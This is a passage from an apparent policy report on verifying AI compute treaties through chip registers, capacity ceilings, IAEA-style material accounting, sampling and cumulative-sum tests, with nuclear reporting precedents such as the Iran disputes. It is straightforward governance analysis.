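| Bandwidth between groups of chips | No lasting change | Up if the new servers have faster links | Little change for existing groups | Up or down |
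| Largest closely connected set | No lasting change | Often the same number of chips, but faster ones | Up if the new racks join the network | Up or down |
| Power | No change | Often up, within the limits of the supply | Up | Almost no change |

### Added chips and better chips

For most of the hardware limits in these proposals, the useful quantity is the total computing power of a site,

C = Σₘ nₘ · pₘ,

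where nₘ is the number of chips of model m and pₘ is the performance of one such chip in H100-equivalents. To calculate C, an inspector needs to know how many chips of each model the site has. The positions of the chips do not enter into it, and neither do most of the parts that technicians replace, such as cables, processors of other kinds and power supplies.

A rise in C can come from added chips or from better ones. If N is the total number of chips and p̄ = C/N is their average performance, the change between an earlier date (0) and a later one (1) is

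C₁ − C₀ = p̄₀ · (N₁ − N₀) + N₁ · (p̄₁ − p̄₀).

The first term is the gain from added chips, calculated at the old average performance. The second is the gain from better chips, including the extra performance of any added chips that are faster than the old average.

A site with 100,000 H100s has a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the operator replaces 9,000 of the chips in one year with a model twice as fast, the capacity becomes 91,000 × 1 + 9,000 × 2 = 109,000. The number of chips has not changed, so the first term is zero and the whole 9 percent increase comes from better chips. The site's 16-bit performance rises from 9.9 × 10¹⁹ to 10.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the operator would break a cap of 10²⁰ per site without increasing its number of chips.

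If the operator had instead added 9,000 H100s in a new hall, the capacity would also have reached 109,000, but entirely through the first term. A verifier who only counted chips would detect the new hall but miss the refresh. If the number of chips stays the same, capacity rises by a fraction f · (g − 1), where f is the share of chips replaced and g is how many times faster the new ones are. Replacing a third of the chips with a model three times as fast would raise capacity by two thirds.

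The number of chips can fall while capacity rises. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 about 700, so the electricity for 100,000 A100s would supply about 57,000 H100s. An operator who made that exchange would cut the number of chips by 43 percent and raise the site's computing capacity by about 80 percent.

Better chips have accounted for about half of the growth in the largest AI systems. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, reproduces Epoch AI data showing that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips per cluster and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. If performance per chip kept growing at that pace, an operator who kept the number of chips fixed and replaced an equal share every year would eventually see capacity grow by 60 percent a year too.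 Keeping chips for six years instead of three would leave the site further behind the newest hardware but would not slow this growth.

Repairs can be left out of the formula only if the replacement is the same model, which becomes harder to guarantee as a model ages. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent. An operator who can no longer buy a spare may have to replace a whole server with a newer one, which makes the repair a small refresh. The register would therefore have to list the model of every replacement.

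An agreement also has to specify when an old chip stops counting. In the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. If the 9,000 old H100s in the example stayed in a storeroom, the site would be counted as having 118,000 H100-equivalents instead of 109,000. This rule discourages operators from keeping working chips in reserve by reporting them as broken, but an honest operator with a slow recycling contractor would also appear to be adding capacity.

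### The threshold of 16

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest and most detailed of the hardware thresholds. They want every group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more memory than 16 H100s, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. They call such a group a covered chip cluster. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore form a covered chip cluster.

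At this scale, the memory rule can bring a cluster under monitoring even if its computing power does not change. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the threshold, so they are not monitored. If a technician replaced one of them with an H200 server, their combined computing power would stay at 16 H100-equivalents, but their memory would rise from 1,280 to about 1,770 gigabytes and the pair would become a covered cluster.

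Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s partly to fit their limits on training. Their draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids those above 10²⁴. They estimate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but would find a forbidden run impractical. Scher and colleagues also think that training at this scale probably poses little risk if states restrict AI research as well. The threshold would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

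They acknowledge that the threshold is low enough to be hard to enforce. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They call their numbers best guesses and say that the threshold might have to fall to 8. Better training methods could push it down further. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, 16 H100s a year from now could do the work that takes 48 today. Their draft restricts research partly to stop this trend.

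At a large site, the threshold would not help inspectors decide which differences to ignore. A site with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times the threshold capacity, and nearly every rack exceeds the threshold on its own. The draft has inspectors monitor how chips are used but does not cap a site's capacity, so growth at a declared site is not in itself a breach. The low threshold matters most for chips that leave the site. At the replacement rates for ordinary repair and for Titan, a site of this size would take from less than a day to about 12 days to remove 17 chips, enough for a new covered cluster. A refresh that replaced 17,000 to 33,000 chips a year would release enough each year for 1,000 to 2,000 such clusters.

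A register of 100,000 chips that was 99.9 percent accurate would leave 100 chips in doubt, six times the threshold. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 16 H100s would need two years for a forbidden run, so a violator who wanted to finish in a month would need about 390. A verifier could therefore tolerate a small unexplained difference at one site for a while, but would have to add up such differences across sites and years. The tolerance would also have to shrink if training methods improved.

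### Slow layers and fast layers

The capacity formula requires a current list of chips, but a verifier can learn a lot from parts of the site that rarely change. It makes sense to divide the baseline into layers by how fast they change.

Land and buildings change most slowly, followed by the grid connection, substations, backup generators and cooling plant. Operators change these through construction projects that take months or years. Racks and the fixed cabling between them change with each expansion or refresh. The set of installed chips changes daily, and the settings that determine which chips work together can change within milliseconds. Inspectors could use design information verification (DIV) for the slow layers and keep a running account of the chips.

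Satellite images can supply part of the slow baseline, because the visible equipment indicates the size of a site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of about 10 megawatts typically rejects its heat through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are unusual for a building of that size. At 1 megawatt the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Images miss some equipment even at large sites. The Federation of American Scientists notes that operators usually house water-cooled chillers indoors, that substations in hot countries may stand inside buildings, and that the power plant may be elsewhere. Inspectors would have to go inside to read the ratings on the transformers and chillers.

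From those ratings they could calculate a capacity ceiling, the most computing power the site could run:

C_max = e · min(P, H).

Here P is the power the electrical equipment can deliver to the servers, and H is the heat the cooling plant can remove, both in watts. Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so the smaller of the two limits how much power the servers can use. The factor e is the computing power per watt of the most efficient servers the operator could install, counting the power drawn by the whole server, not just the chips.

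Suppose a site's transformers can deliver 100 megawatts to the servers but its chillers can remove the heat from only 60. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the rule of thumb for H100 servers, the site can run at most 60,000. If the agreement allows it 80,000, technicians can replace and rearrange H100 servers all year without risking a breach, and inspectors need not ask about each change. A few new chillers would deserve far more attention than a delivery of 5,000 chips, because they would raise that maximum towards 100,000. Inspectors would have only a handful of changes to explain, each a construction project that the operator had to plan well in advance.

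Inspectors should calculate P from what the equipment can carry with no backup in reserve. This makes the ceiling higher and less useful, but harder to exceed unexpectedly. Otherwise the ceiling depends on the operator's safety margin as well as the physical equipment. IBM doubled the number of GPU servers in its Vela cluster by giving up part of such a margin, and would have exceeded a ceiling based on the old one.

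A ceiling of this kind also limits only the total, so an operator could replace H100s with H200s or join two halls into one cluster without exceeding it. If an agreement limited memory or the number of connected chips, inspectors would need to watch the faster-changing layers as well.

### Why the ceiling rises

The factor e grows as chips improve, even if the building stays the same. The A100 delivers 0.78 TFLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a site with the same transformers and chillers could hold about 1.4 times as much computing power after one year, twice as much after two, and more than five times as much after five.

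Tests of complete systems suggest a similar average with a wide spread. *CEO-DC* (2025) tracks results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train a given model. Energy efficiency doubled in 23 months on average across all the tests, but in 10 to 18 months in three tests based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each of those three figures rests on only two to four results, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But they concern the work that an agreement would probably aim to limit, so verifiers who assumed 40 percent might set the ceiling too low.

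The size of the gap between the ceiling and the limit determines how long the ceiling remains useful. If an agreement allows a site A H100-equivalents and the ceiling starts at C_max, the ceiling reaches the limit after

t = ln(A / C_max) / ln(1.4)

years. For the site with 60 megawatts of cooling and a limit of 80,000, this is about ten months. With a limit twice as high as the ceiling, it is about two years. The actual capacity rises more slowly, because the operator has to buy the new chips and install them, and a refresh of a whole hall is hard to hide from inspectors who are already on site. After t years, though, the slow layers alone no longer prove compliance.

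The rule of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt can also be an outdated starting point, because it describes a chip from 2022. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That average includes old chips, so a site full of the newest ones would have more capacity per megawatt. Inspectors who used the H100 rule for a modern site would underestimate its maximum capacity by a third or more.

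Negotiators could recalculate every ceiling each year using the most efficient chip on sale. An operator would then lose the lighter treatment when its ceiling passed the limit, even if it had installed nothing new. Negotiators could instead write the limit in megawatts, which inspectors could check against equipment that rarely changes, but they would have to accept computing power growing as fast as efficiency. A third approach is to restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. If states enforced that rule, the ceiling would stop rising once operators had installed the best existing designs. The draft also lets its governing council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows for replacement and modest expansion. The cap would have to be in H100-equivalents, since a cap on the number of chips would let every replacement add capacity.

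Most of the growth should still be visible in the slow layers, even as the ceiling rises. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If their efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power they need grows about 1.8-fold a year. Operators cannot find that much power by refreshing old halls alone, so they have to build new ones. The largest data centers fit this pattern, as the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

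Chips removed in a refresh are harder to account for in this way, because a ceiling limits only what can run at the site it covers. The 9,000 H100s in the worked example could run anywhere with enough electricity. They would need about 9 megawatts, just under the 10 megawatts above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

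## Keeping a running account of the chips

A capacity ceiling limits what a site can run, but it does not show which chips are inside or where the old ones went. To track the chips, a verifier could use the accounting method that inspectors apply to nuclear material. The operator would keep a register of the model, serial number and location of each of its AI chips and update it with every change, and inspectors would check it at intervals. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also lists the links between chips.

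Inspectors verify the whole stock of chips once to set a baseline. Afterwards, they compare the chips in the building with that baseline, updated with the changes the operator has recorded. When the operator honestly records a repair or refresh, the register still matches the building, so inspectors have no discrepancy to ask about.

### The balance

The gap between the books and the count at the end of an accounting period is what the IAEA calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

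MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the physical inventory (the quantity counted or measured) at the beginning, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200, ships 180 and then measures 515, its book inventory is 520 kilograms and its MUF is 5 kilograms.

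At a plant that handles powder or liquid, measurement errors alone produce some material unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA's standard for the uncertainty of a material balance ranges from 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant to 1 percent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. Inspectors therefore test whether measurement error could explain the gap, and they usually set the test so that an honest plant fails it about 1 percent of the time. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, which does not mean that anyone diverted it.

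Inspectors can count the sealed fuel rods in a store, so a gap between the count and the records can't be excused in the same way. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a gap at a site that holds only countable items is a serious problem, because either something is lost, stolen or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is inadequate.

AI chips are items too. For each model m, the balance is

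Uₘ = Oₘ + Rₘ − Dₘ − Fₘ,

where O is the opening stock, R the receipts, D the removals and F the number of chips that inspectors find. U is the unexplained difference, and it should be zero. Inspectors need a separate balance for each model, since a single total would let a missing H100 cancel out an extra chip several times as fast.

The sign of U matters more here than in nuclear safeguards. A positive U means chips are missing, and a negative U means the building holds more chips than the register lists. Nuclear inspectors worry chiefly about losses, because missing material may be used to make a weapon. If an agreement limits the capacity of each site, surplus chips are the more direct sign of a breach, but missing chips may be running somewhere else, so a verifier would have to follow up both.

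Let M be the number of listed chips that inspectors cannot find, and E the number of chips they find that the register does not list. Then U = M − E, so U is zero at a site with 100 missing chips and 100 extra ones. The NRC warns that even an inventory difference of zero is no evidence that nothing has been stolen. If the register lists serial numbers, inspectors can apply a stricter test and require both M and E to be zero.

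A running account must also record the chips that are removed, which existing records often omit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers how US officials could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Officials could compare serial numbers with export filings, but the filings show total shipments over the years, not what is on site today. A data center that had received 30,000 chips and scrapped 10,000 would appear to be missing a third of them. The United States does require inventory logs from a small group of data centers that it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips.

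### Why the books would not quite close

M and E would seldom both be zero on the day of a count, even at an honest site. A failed chip may be at the manufacturer for repair while the register still lists it in its server. This error is easy to prevent if the register has a separate status for chips away for repair, with the date each one left.

Swapped boards cause a less obvious error. Suppose one chip fails on a circuit board that carries eight, and the repairer exchanges the whole board but the technician records only one replacement. The register now lists seven chips that have left and omits seven that have arrived, so M and E are both 7 and U is zero. A mistyped serial number similarly makes one chip appear missing and one appear extra.

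Technicians also move working chips between servers, as they did at the Titan supercomputer. These moves do not change the balance if the account covers the whole site. The IAEA similarly treats most facilities as a single material balance area, and operators do not report movements within it. If each hall had its own account, every move between halls would require two entries, and each entry could be late or wrong.

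Late entries are likely to be the most common error. If r chips arrive each day and staff take τ days on average to record each one, about r · τ chips are in the building but not yet in the register. The same formula gives the number that have left but are still listed. At a site with 100,000 chips that replaces half a percent of them a year, a two-day delay would leave about three arrivals unrecorded at any time. At Titan's rate of about 9 percent a year, it would leave about 50.

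A refresh would produce far more. If an operator replaced 10,000 chips in 30 days and staff were two days behind, about 670 new chips would be missing from the register and a similar number of old ones would still be on it. An inspector who counted that day could not tell the 670 from a batch the operator meant to hide. Inspectors could sensibly count between refreshes, or have the operator bring the register up to date by an agreed hour. Nuclear accountants similarly treat any change on the day of a physical inventory as having happened before the inventory.

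Waiting a few days distinguishes most late entries from hidden chips, because staff will have caught up on their records by then, while a concealed chip will still be missing from the list. A mismatched serial number belongs to one particular chip, so the operator has to say where that chip came from or went, which isn't possible for a few missing kilograms of powder.

Operators would need to be able to correct mistakes in a chip register without erasing the original entries. Under INFCIRC/153, each correction must identify the earlier entry it refers to. A register should follow the same rule, or an operator could remove a mismatch by editing the list after inspectors had found it.

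False entries are more dangerous than late ones because they can hide missing chips by making the account balance. IAEA specialists use the term "MUF tuner" for an entry, such as a discard or a loss, that an operator could use to set material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value if nobody verified the entry. For chips, the obvious MUF tuner is a scrapping record. An operator could send 500 chips to a secret site, record that a recycler had shredded them, and show no chips missing. Scher and colleagues' draft would block this route by requiring inspectors to certify the destruction of old chips.

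The NRC grades its response to a gap by size, which seems a good model for chips. At the warning level, the plant's own safeguards staff investigate and document the probable cause. If nobody can explain a significant gap, the operator normally has to take a new inventory. If a major gap remains after a thorough investigation, the plant must be shut down, cleaned out and measured again. A verifier of chips could also grade by age, leaving a three-day mismatch to the operator's clerks but treating a three-month one as a possible violation.

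### Testing the register by sample

Counting every chip at a large site is slow. At one minute per chip, 100,000 chips would take about 1,700 hours of work, and technicians may have to open running servers to show the labels. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample instead.

Suppose that d of the N entries in a register are false, because the chip is not there or is a different model. A random check hits a true entry with probability 1 − d/N, so n checks all miss the false ones with probability of about (1 − d/N)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

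P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ.

For N = 100,000 and d = 1,000, a sample of 300 gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The IAEA turns the question round and asks how many items inspectors must check:

n = N · (1 − β^(1/d)),

rounded up, where β is the chance of missing every false item that the inspectors are willing to accept. With the same figures and β = 0.05, this also gives 300. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe it as an approximation to the exact formula for finding at least one defective item. The table applies it to a register of 100,000 chips. The IAEA commonly works with a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the case.

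| False entries | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 390 | 178 | 589 | 766 |
| 100 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 17 | 3,996 | 12,668 | 16,157 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the site. Three hundred checks would do equally well at a site with a million chips and 10,000 false entries. But the sample has to grow quickly as the share falls. With about 390 H100s, the number in the table, a violator could finish a training run forbidden under Scher and colleagues' limits in a month. Inspectors could look for that many false entries in a few days. To look for 17, just enough chips to exceed Scher and colleagues' threshold for a monitored cluster, they would have to check one chip in six.

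Repeated visits help if the false entries stay in the register. With 100 false entries, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of finding one. Drawing a fresh sample every month would raise the chance to 97 percent over a year. The operator must submit its register before the inspectors draw the sample, and must not know in advance which chips they will choose. Otherwise it could correct those entries and leave the rest.

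If inspectors find one false entry in a sample of 300, the best estimate is that about 330 of the 100,000 entries are false, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 1,800. The IAEA's sampling plans allow a further sample when the first turns up a defect, and chip inspectors would need the same option before accusing anyone.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false item they check. If they recognize a false item with probability q, the effective share of false entries falls from d/N to q · d/N, so inspectors who miss half the false items they check need about 600 checks instead of 300. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. If a dummy is perfect, q is zero and no sample is large enough, so inspectors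 cannot rely on the label alone to identify a chip.

Inspectors would not always have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random and requiring the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. They expect this to add little to the chip swaps data centers already do. But this check can test only whether the owner still has the chips.

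### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors who check a sample of the register's entries against the racks can find that chips have left without a record, or that an entry names a slower model than the one installed, but they cannot find a chip that has no entry. If every entry were accurate but 20,000 chips were unlisted, the site would pass every time, whatever the size of the sample. An operator trying to exceed a limit on the site's capacity would use unlisted chips.

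Inspectors therefore also have to choose places in the building at random and check whether the chips they find there are listed. This requires a larger sample, because hidden chips are likely to be grouped together. Suppose a site has 3,125 declared racks of 32 chips, and the operator has put 1,000 unlisted chips into 32 more racks. Inspectors would need to open about 280 racks, holding 9,000 chips, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with unlisted chips. If the unlisted chips were spread evenly through the site, checking about 300 chips would be enough.

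Even this calculation assumes that inspectors know every place where a rack could stand. An operator hiding chips would put them in a room missing from the floor plan, or in a container in the yard. The slow layers of the baseline also help here, since inspectors who have measured the building and traced its power lines know which places they can choose from. Running 1,000 H100s takes about a megawatt, which is hard to supply to a storeroom without new cables and cooling. Boxed chips need no power, so inspectors also have to open the boxes.

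Sites can also lend each other equipment. The IAEA sometimes inspects two or more facilities at or near the same time, because a state could move material from one to another between visits and have inspectors count it twice. Serial numbers make this harder to do with chips, because a borrowed chip would have the wrong number unless someone had altered it.

An account of declared sites cannot reveal an undeclared one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Baker is still fairly optimistic about AI, arguing that with enough preparation, states could reduce the problems of verifying a chip-based treaty to ones they have already managed in nuclear arms control. But part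 of that preparation would have to go beyond accounting for declared sites.

### Growth in small steps

Suppose a verifier accepts changes in capacity of up to 5 percent between monthly visits, to allow for errors and unfinished paperwork. An operator that adds 2 percent a month passes every check. After a year, its capacity has grown by about 27 percent (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27).

The test fails because it compares each inspection with the last one, so the reference rises as the operator adds capacity. If inspectors compared each month's capacity with the opening figure, they would find a rise of 4.0 percent in the second month and 6.1 percent in the third, and the third month's rise would set off an alarm. The verifier should therefore use the opening capacity as its reference and adjust it only for changes it has approved. If the parties agreed in June to a new hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the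 reference would rise by 10,000 in June.

Small mismatches can accumulate in the same way. If inspectors find 40 unlisted chips every quarter, and each time the operator blames slow clerks and corrects the records, every balance closes after the correction. Yet 160 chips have joined the site in a year without a prior record of their arrival. For this reason, the IAEA calculates cumulative MUF, the sum of MUF over several periods. A verifier of chips should likewise keep a total of all mismatches, including those the operator has since corrected.

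Inspectors still need to compare each count with the one from their last visit, because this shows when something changed and can reveal movements that comparison with the fixed reference misses. An operator that removed 4,000 H100-equivalents in spring and added 8,000 in autumn would end the year at 104,000, only 4 percent above its reference of 100,000. Inspectors who had counted 96,000 in summer would see a rise of more than 8 percent and would want to know where the new chips came from.

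### The cumulative-sum test

A verifier with a complete list of serial numbers from the floor hardly needs statistics. But full counts would be rare, and between them the verifier would have to rely on estimates, for example from a sample of racks or from the site's electricity use. Suppose that it estimates the number of chips at a site each month and subtracts the number in the register, and that the result has a standard error of 1,000 chips. To avoid bothering honest operators, it might act only on a gap of more than 3,000 chips. An operator hiding 1,000 chips would then have a 2.3 percent chance of being caught in any month, and about 24 percent over a year.

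The cumulative-sum test, also known as Page's test, uses the fact that the small gaps of a dishonest site all tend to point the same way. If xₜ is the gap in month t, the verifier calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Each month it adds the new gap to the running total and subtracts a fixed allowance k. At an honest site the gaps average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. At a site with hidden chips the total tends to climb.

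The best k is half the shift the verifier wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, no other value detects that shift faster at the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of 1,000 hidden chips, k is 500. Four monthly gaps of 1,400, −200, 1,900 and 800 would then bring the total to 900, 200, 1,600 and 1,900. None of these gaps exceeds the simple limit of 3,000, but the final total is more than a third of the way to an alarm at h = 5,000.

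The hidden chips add an average of 1,000 a month to the total and the allowance subtracts 500, so the total should reach 5,000 after about ten months. SigmaXL, a vendor of statistics software, calculates 10.4 months. At a site with no hidden chips, a test for both gains and losses would raise a false alarm once every 465 months, or about 39 years.

The threshold h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the verifier lowered h to 4,000, it would find the hidden chips after about 8.4 months but would get a false alarm every 168 months instead of every 465. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) uses its threshold for the same trade-off. False alarms also add up across sites. With 500 sites and h = 5,000, the verifier would suspect an honest operator about once a month.

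Starting the total at h/2 instead of zero softens the trade-off. By SigmaXL's figures, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 months to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 months. It works best if the hidden chips are there from the start, so it would suit a newly opened account.

Another approach is to run two tests on the same data. *Page's trend test*, the documentation for software from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes one test for abrupt losses and one for protracted losses, each with its own h and k. In *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014) added the test to a model that engineers use to design safeguards, and they consider it effective against both kinds of loss. The compromise remains, though. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*,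 which compares such tests on idealized data from a reprocessing plant, starts from the premise that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest.

For the test to work on chips, the monthly errors must be independent and must not lean consistently in one direction. Inspectors can make the errors independent by drawing a new sample of racks each time. But a badly calibrated power meter would produce the same error every month, and the total would climb even at a site that was following the rules. Nuclear accountants have a related difficulty, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so one bad measurement distorts two balances in opposite directions. For this reason, *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, which compares one cumulative test a year with more frequent testing, also tries the tests on balances transformed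 to make them independent.

The other condition is that the operator hides enough chips. An operator that knew the allowance could stay below it. If it hid 400 chips, the total would fall by an average of 100 a month, and only an unlucky series of errors would set off the alarm. That would take about five years on average. Since that many H100s could finish a forbidden run in a month, a test based on estimates this rough could not replace full counts. The NRC regards physical inventories as the most reliable way to detect slow losses.

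### One year at a site of 100,000 chips

A made-up example shows how the two methods compare. A site opens the year with 100,000 H100s in ten equal halls, and inspectors verify all of them. During the year, technicians replace 2,000 failed chips with others of the same model. In spring, the operator clears one hall of its 10,000 H100s and installs 8,000 newer chips, each of which is twice as fast as an H100 and needs more power. In October, the operator puts another 1,000 H100s into a former storeroom and does not record them.

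At the December count, the register is a few days out of date. Fifteen failed chips are with the repairer but still listed, and ten replacements are in the racks but not yet listed. Inspectors count every chip in the building and find 98,995.

| | Against the fixed baseline | Against the running account |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that should be there | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Chips found | 98,995 | 98,995 |
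| Expected but missing (M) | 12,015 | 15 |
| Found but not expected (E) | 11,010 | 1,010 |
| Differences to explain | 23,025 | 1,025 |

An inspector with only the baseline would have 23,025 serial numbers to ask about, of which the 1,000 hidden chips make up about 4 percent. The total chip count would not help, because by that measure the site appears to have shrunk by 1 percent, while by the capacity formula it has grown by 7 percent, from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 107,000.

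The opening stock of 100,000 chips plus 10,000 receipts minus 12,000 removals gives a running account of 98,000. Subtracting the 98,995 chips counted leaves an unexplained difference of −995, which is 15 missing chips minus 1,010 extra ones. Within a week the clerks have dealt with the 25 late entries, leaving 1,000 extra chips of one model in one room, for which the operator has no entry. If inspectors had also counted at the end of September and found nothing wrong, they would know that the chips had arrived since then, and would have three months of deliveries to check instead of twelve.

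They would also know how much the discovery matters. The register accounts for 106,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips in the storeroom bring the total to 107,000. Under a limit of 110,000, the operator would have broken its duty to report but stayed within the limit.

All of this depends on a full count. Checking only 300 entries from the register would have given the inspectors less than a 5 percent chance of noticing even one of the 15 missing chips, and no chance of finding the storeroom. Picking 300 chips at random from the whole building would have given them about a 95 percent chance of finding the storeroom, provided it was on their plan.

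The baseline works even less well if the operator, instead of buying the 1,000 extra H100s, keeps 1,000 from the hall it cleared in spring and records that all 10,000 have left. Inspectors who compared serial numbers with the baseline would still have 21,025 differences to explain, but none would be a hidden chip, because all 1,000 were there when the year began. Inspectors using the running account could identify the hidden chips, because the register lists their serial numbers as removed.

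## What operators would have to report, and when

Inspectors can keep an up-to-date record of the chips only if operators report changes. If operators reported too little, inspectors would be checking the building against an old list, but if they had to announce every replacement in advance, servers would sit idle while they waited. Officials who wrote the rules for nuclear safeguards, reactor safety and arms control faced the same tradeoff, and their deadlines are a useful starting point.

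### Design changes at a nuclear plant

The reporting deadlines for nuclear plants are set in the subsidiary arrangements, a technical annex to each state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017) is a model text that states adapt, and its Code 3.1 covers information about a plant's design.

A state has to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it or to authorize construction, whichever comes first. It sends a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and an updated one, based on the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives. For an existing plant, the state must report a significant change as soon as the operator decides on it, and again as soon as possible after the work is finished. It can report other changes in the first routine report on nuclear material after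 the work ends.

The reporting period for a significant change starts with the decision to make it, often months before work begins, while the period for a minor change starts when the work is complete. Each plant's Facility Attachment lists changes that count as significant there, so the operator and the agency can settle most disagreements in advance. A data center could have a similar attachment that lists its transformers, its chillers and the cables between its buildings.

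The UK Government's draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* would define significant design changes in general terms, as changes to a facility's purpose or type, the category of its nuclear material, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. An operator planning one of these would have to send preliminary design information to the Office for Nuclear Regulation as soon as it made the decision, and the final design at least 200 days before work started. It would have to report any other design change within 15 days, rather than the current 30.

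Most of this list would apply to a data center. Design capacity corresponds to the power and cooling that set the capacity ceiling, and maximum inventory to the number of chips the halls can hold. The category of material corresponds to the chip model, so an operator that replaced H100s with faster chips would change the category even if the building stayed the same.

### The dispute with Iran

Under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, a state could wait to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, by which time it might have finished the building. The agency tightened the code in the early 1990s. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. In 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow, and said it had declared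 the plant earlier than the old code required.

The agency does not accept that a state can go back to the earlier code. Its director general repeated in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) that the modified code is a legal obligation for Iran, that Iran cannot change it unilaterally, and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending it. The legal argument depends on how an annex comes into force, which matters once a state has a plant to hide. Negotiators of a computing agreement would do well to write the reporting deadlines into the agreement itself, or at least to specify how states adopt and amend the annex.

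In early 2023 inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group, the agency called this a substantial change to the design information for producing highly enriched uranium and said Iran had not announced it in advance. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the agency's report incorrect. The agency began to inspect the plant more often and more intensively. This is the closest nuclear parallel to recabling a data center, because the machines were the same and only the connections between them had changed.

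A state can also declare a plant and then keep inspectors out. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. The IAEA cancelled its first design check there in June 2025, the month in which Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and asked in February 2026 to carry it out as soon as possible. Iran replied that month that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). As of November 2026 Iran had still not let the agency inspect the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors can use a declaration to decide where to look, but they have to visit to check it. A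 reporting duty for data centers would therefore be worth little without a right to visit soon after each report.

### Letting operators screen their own changes

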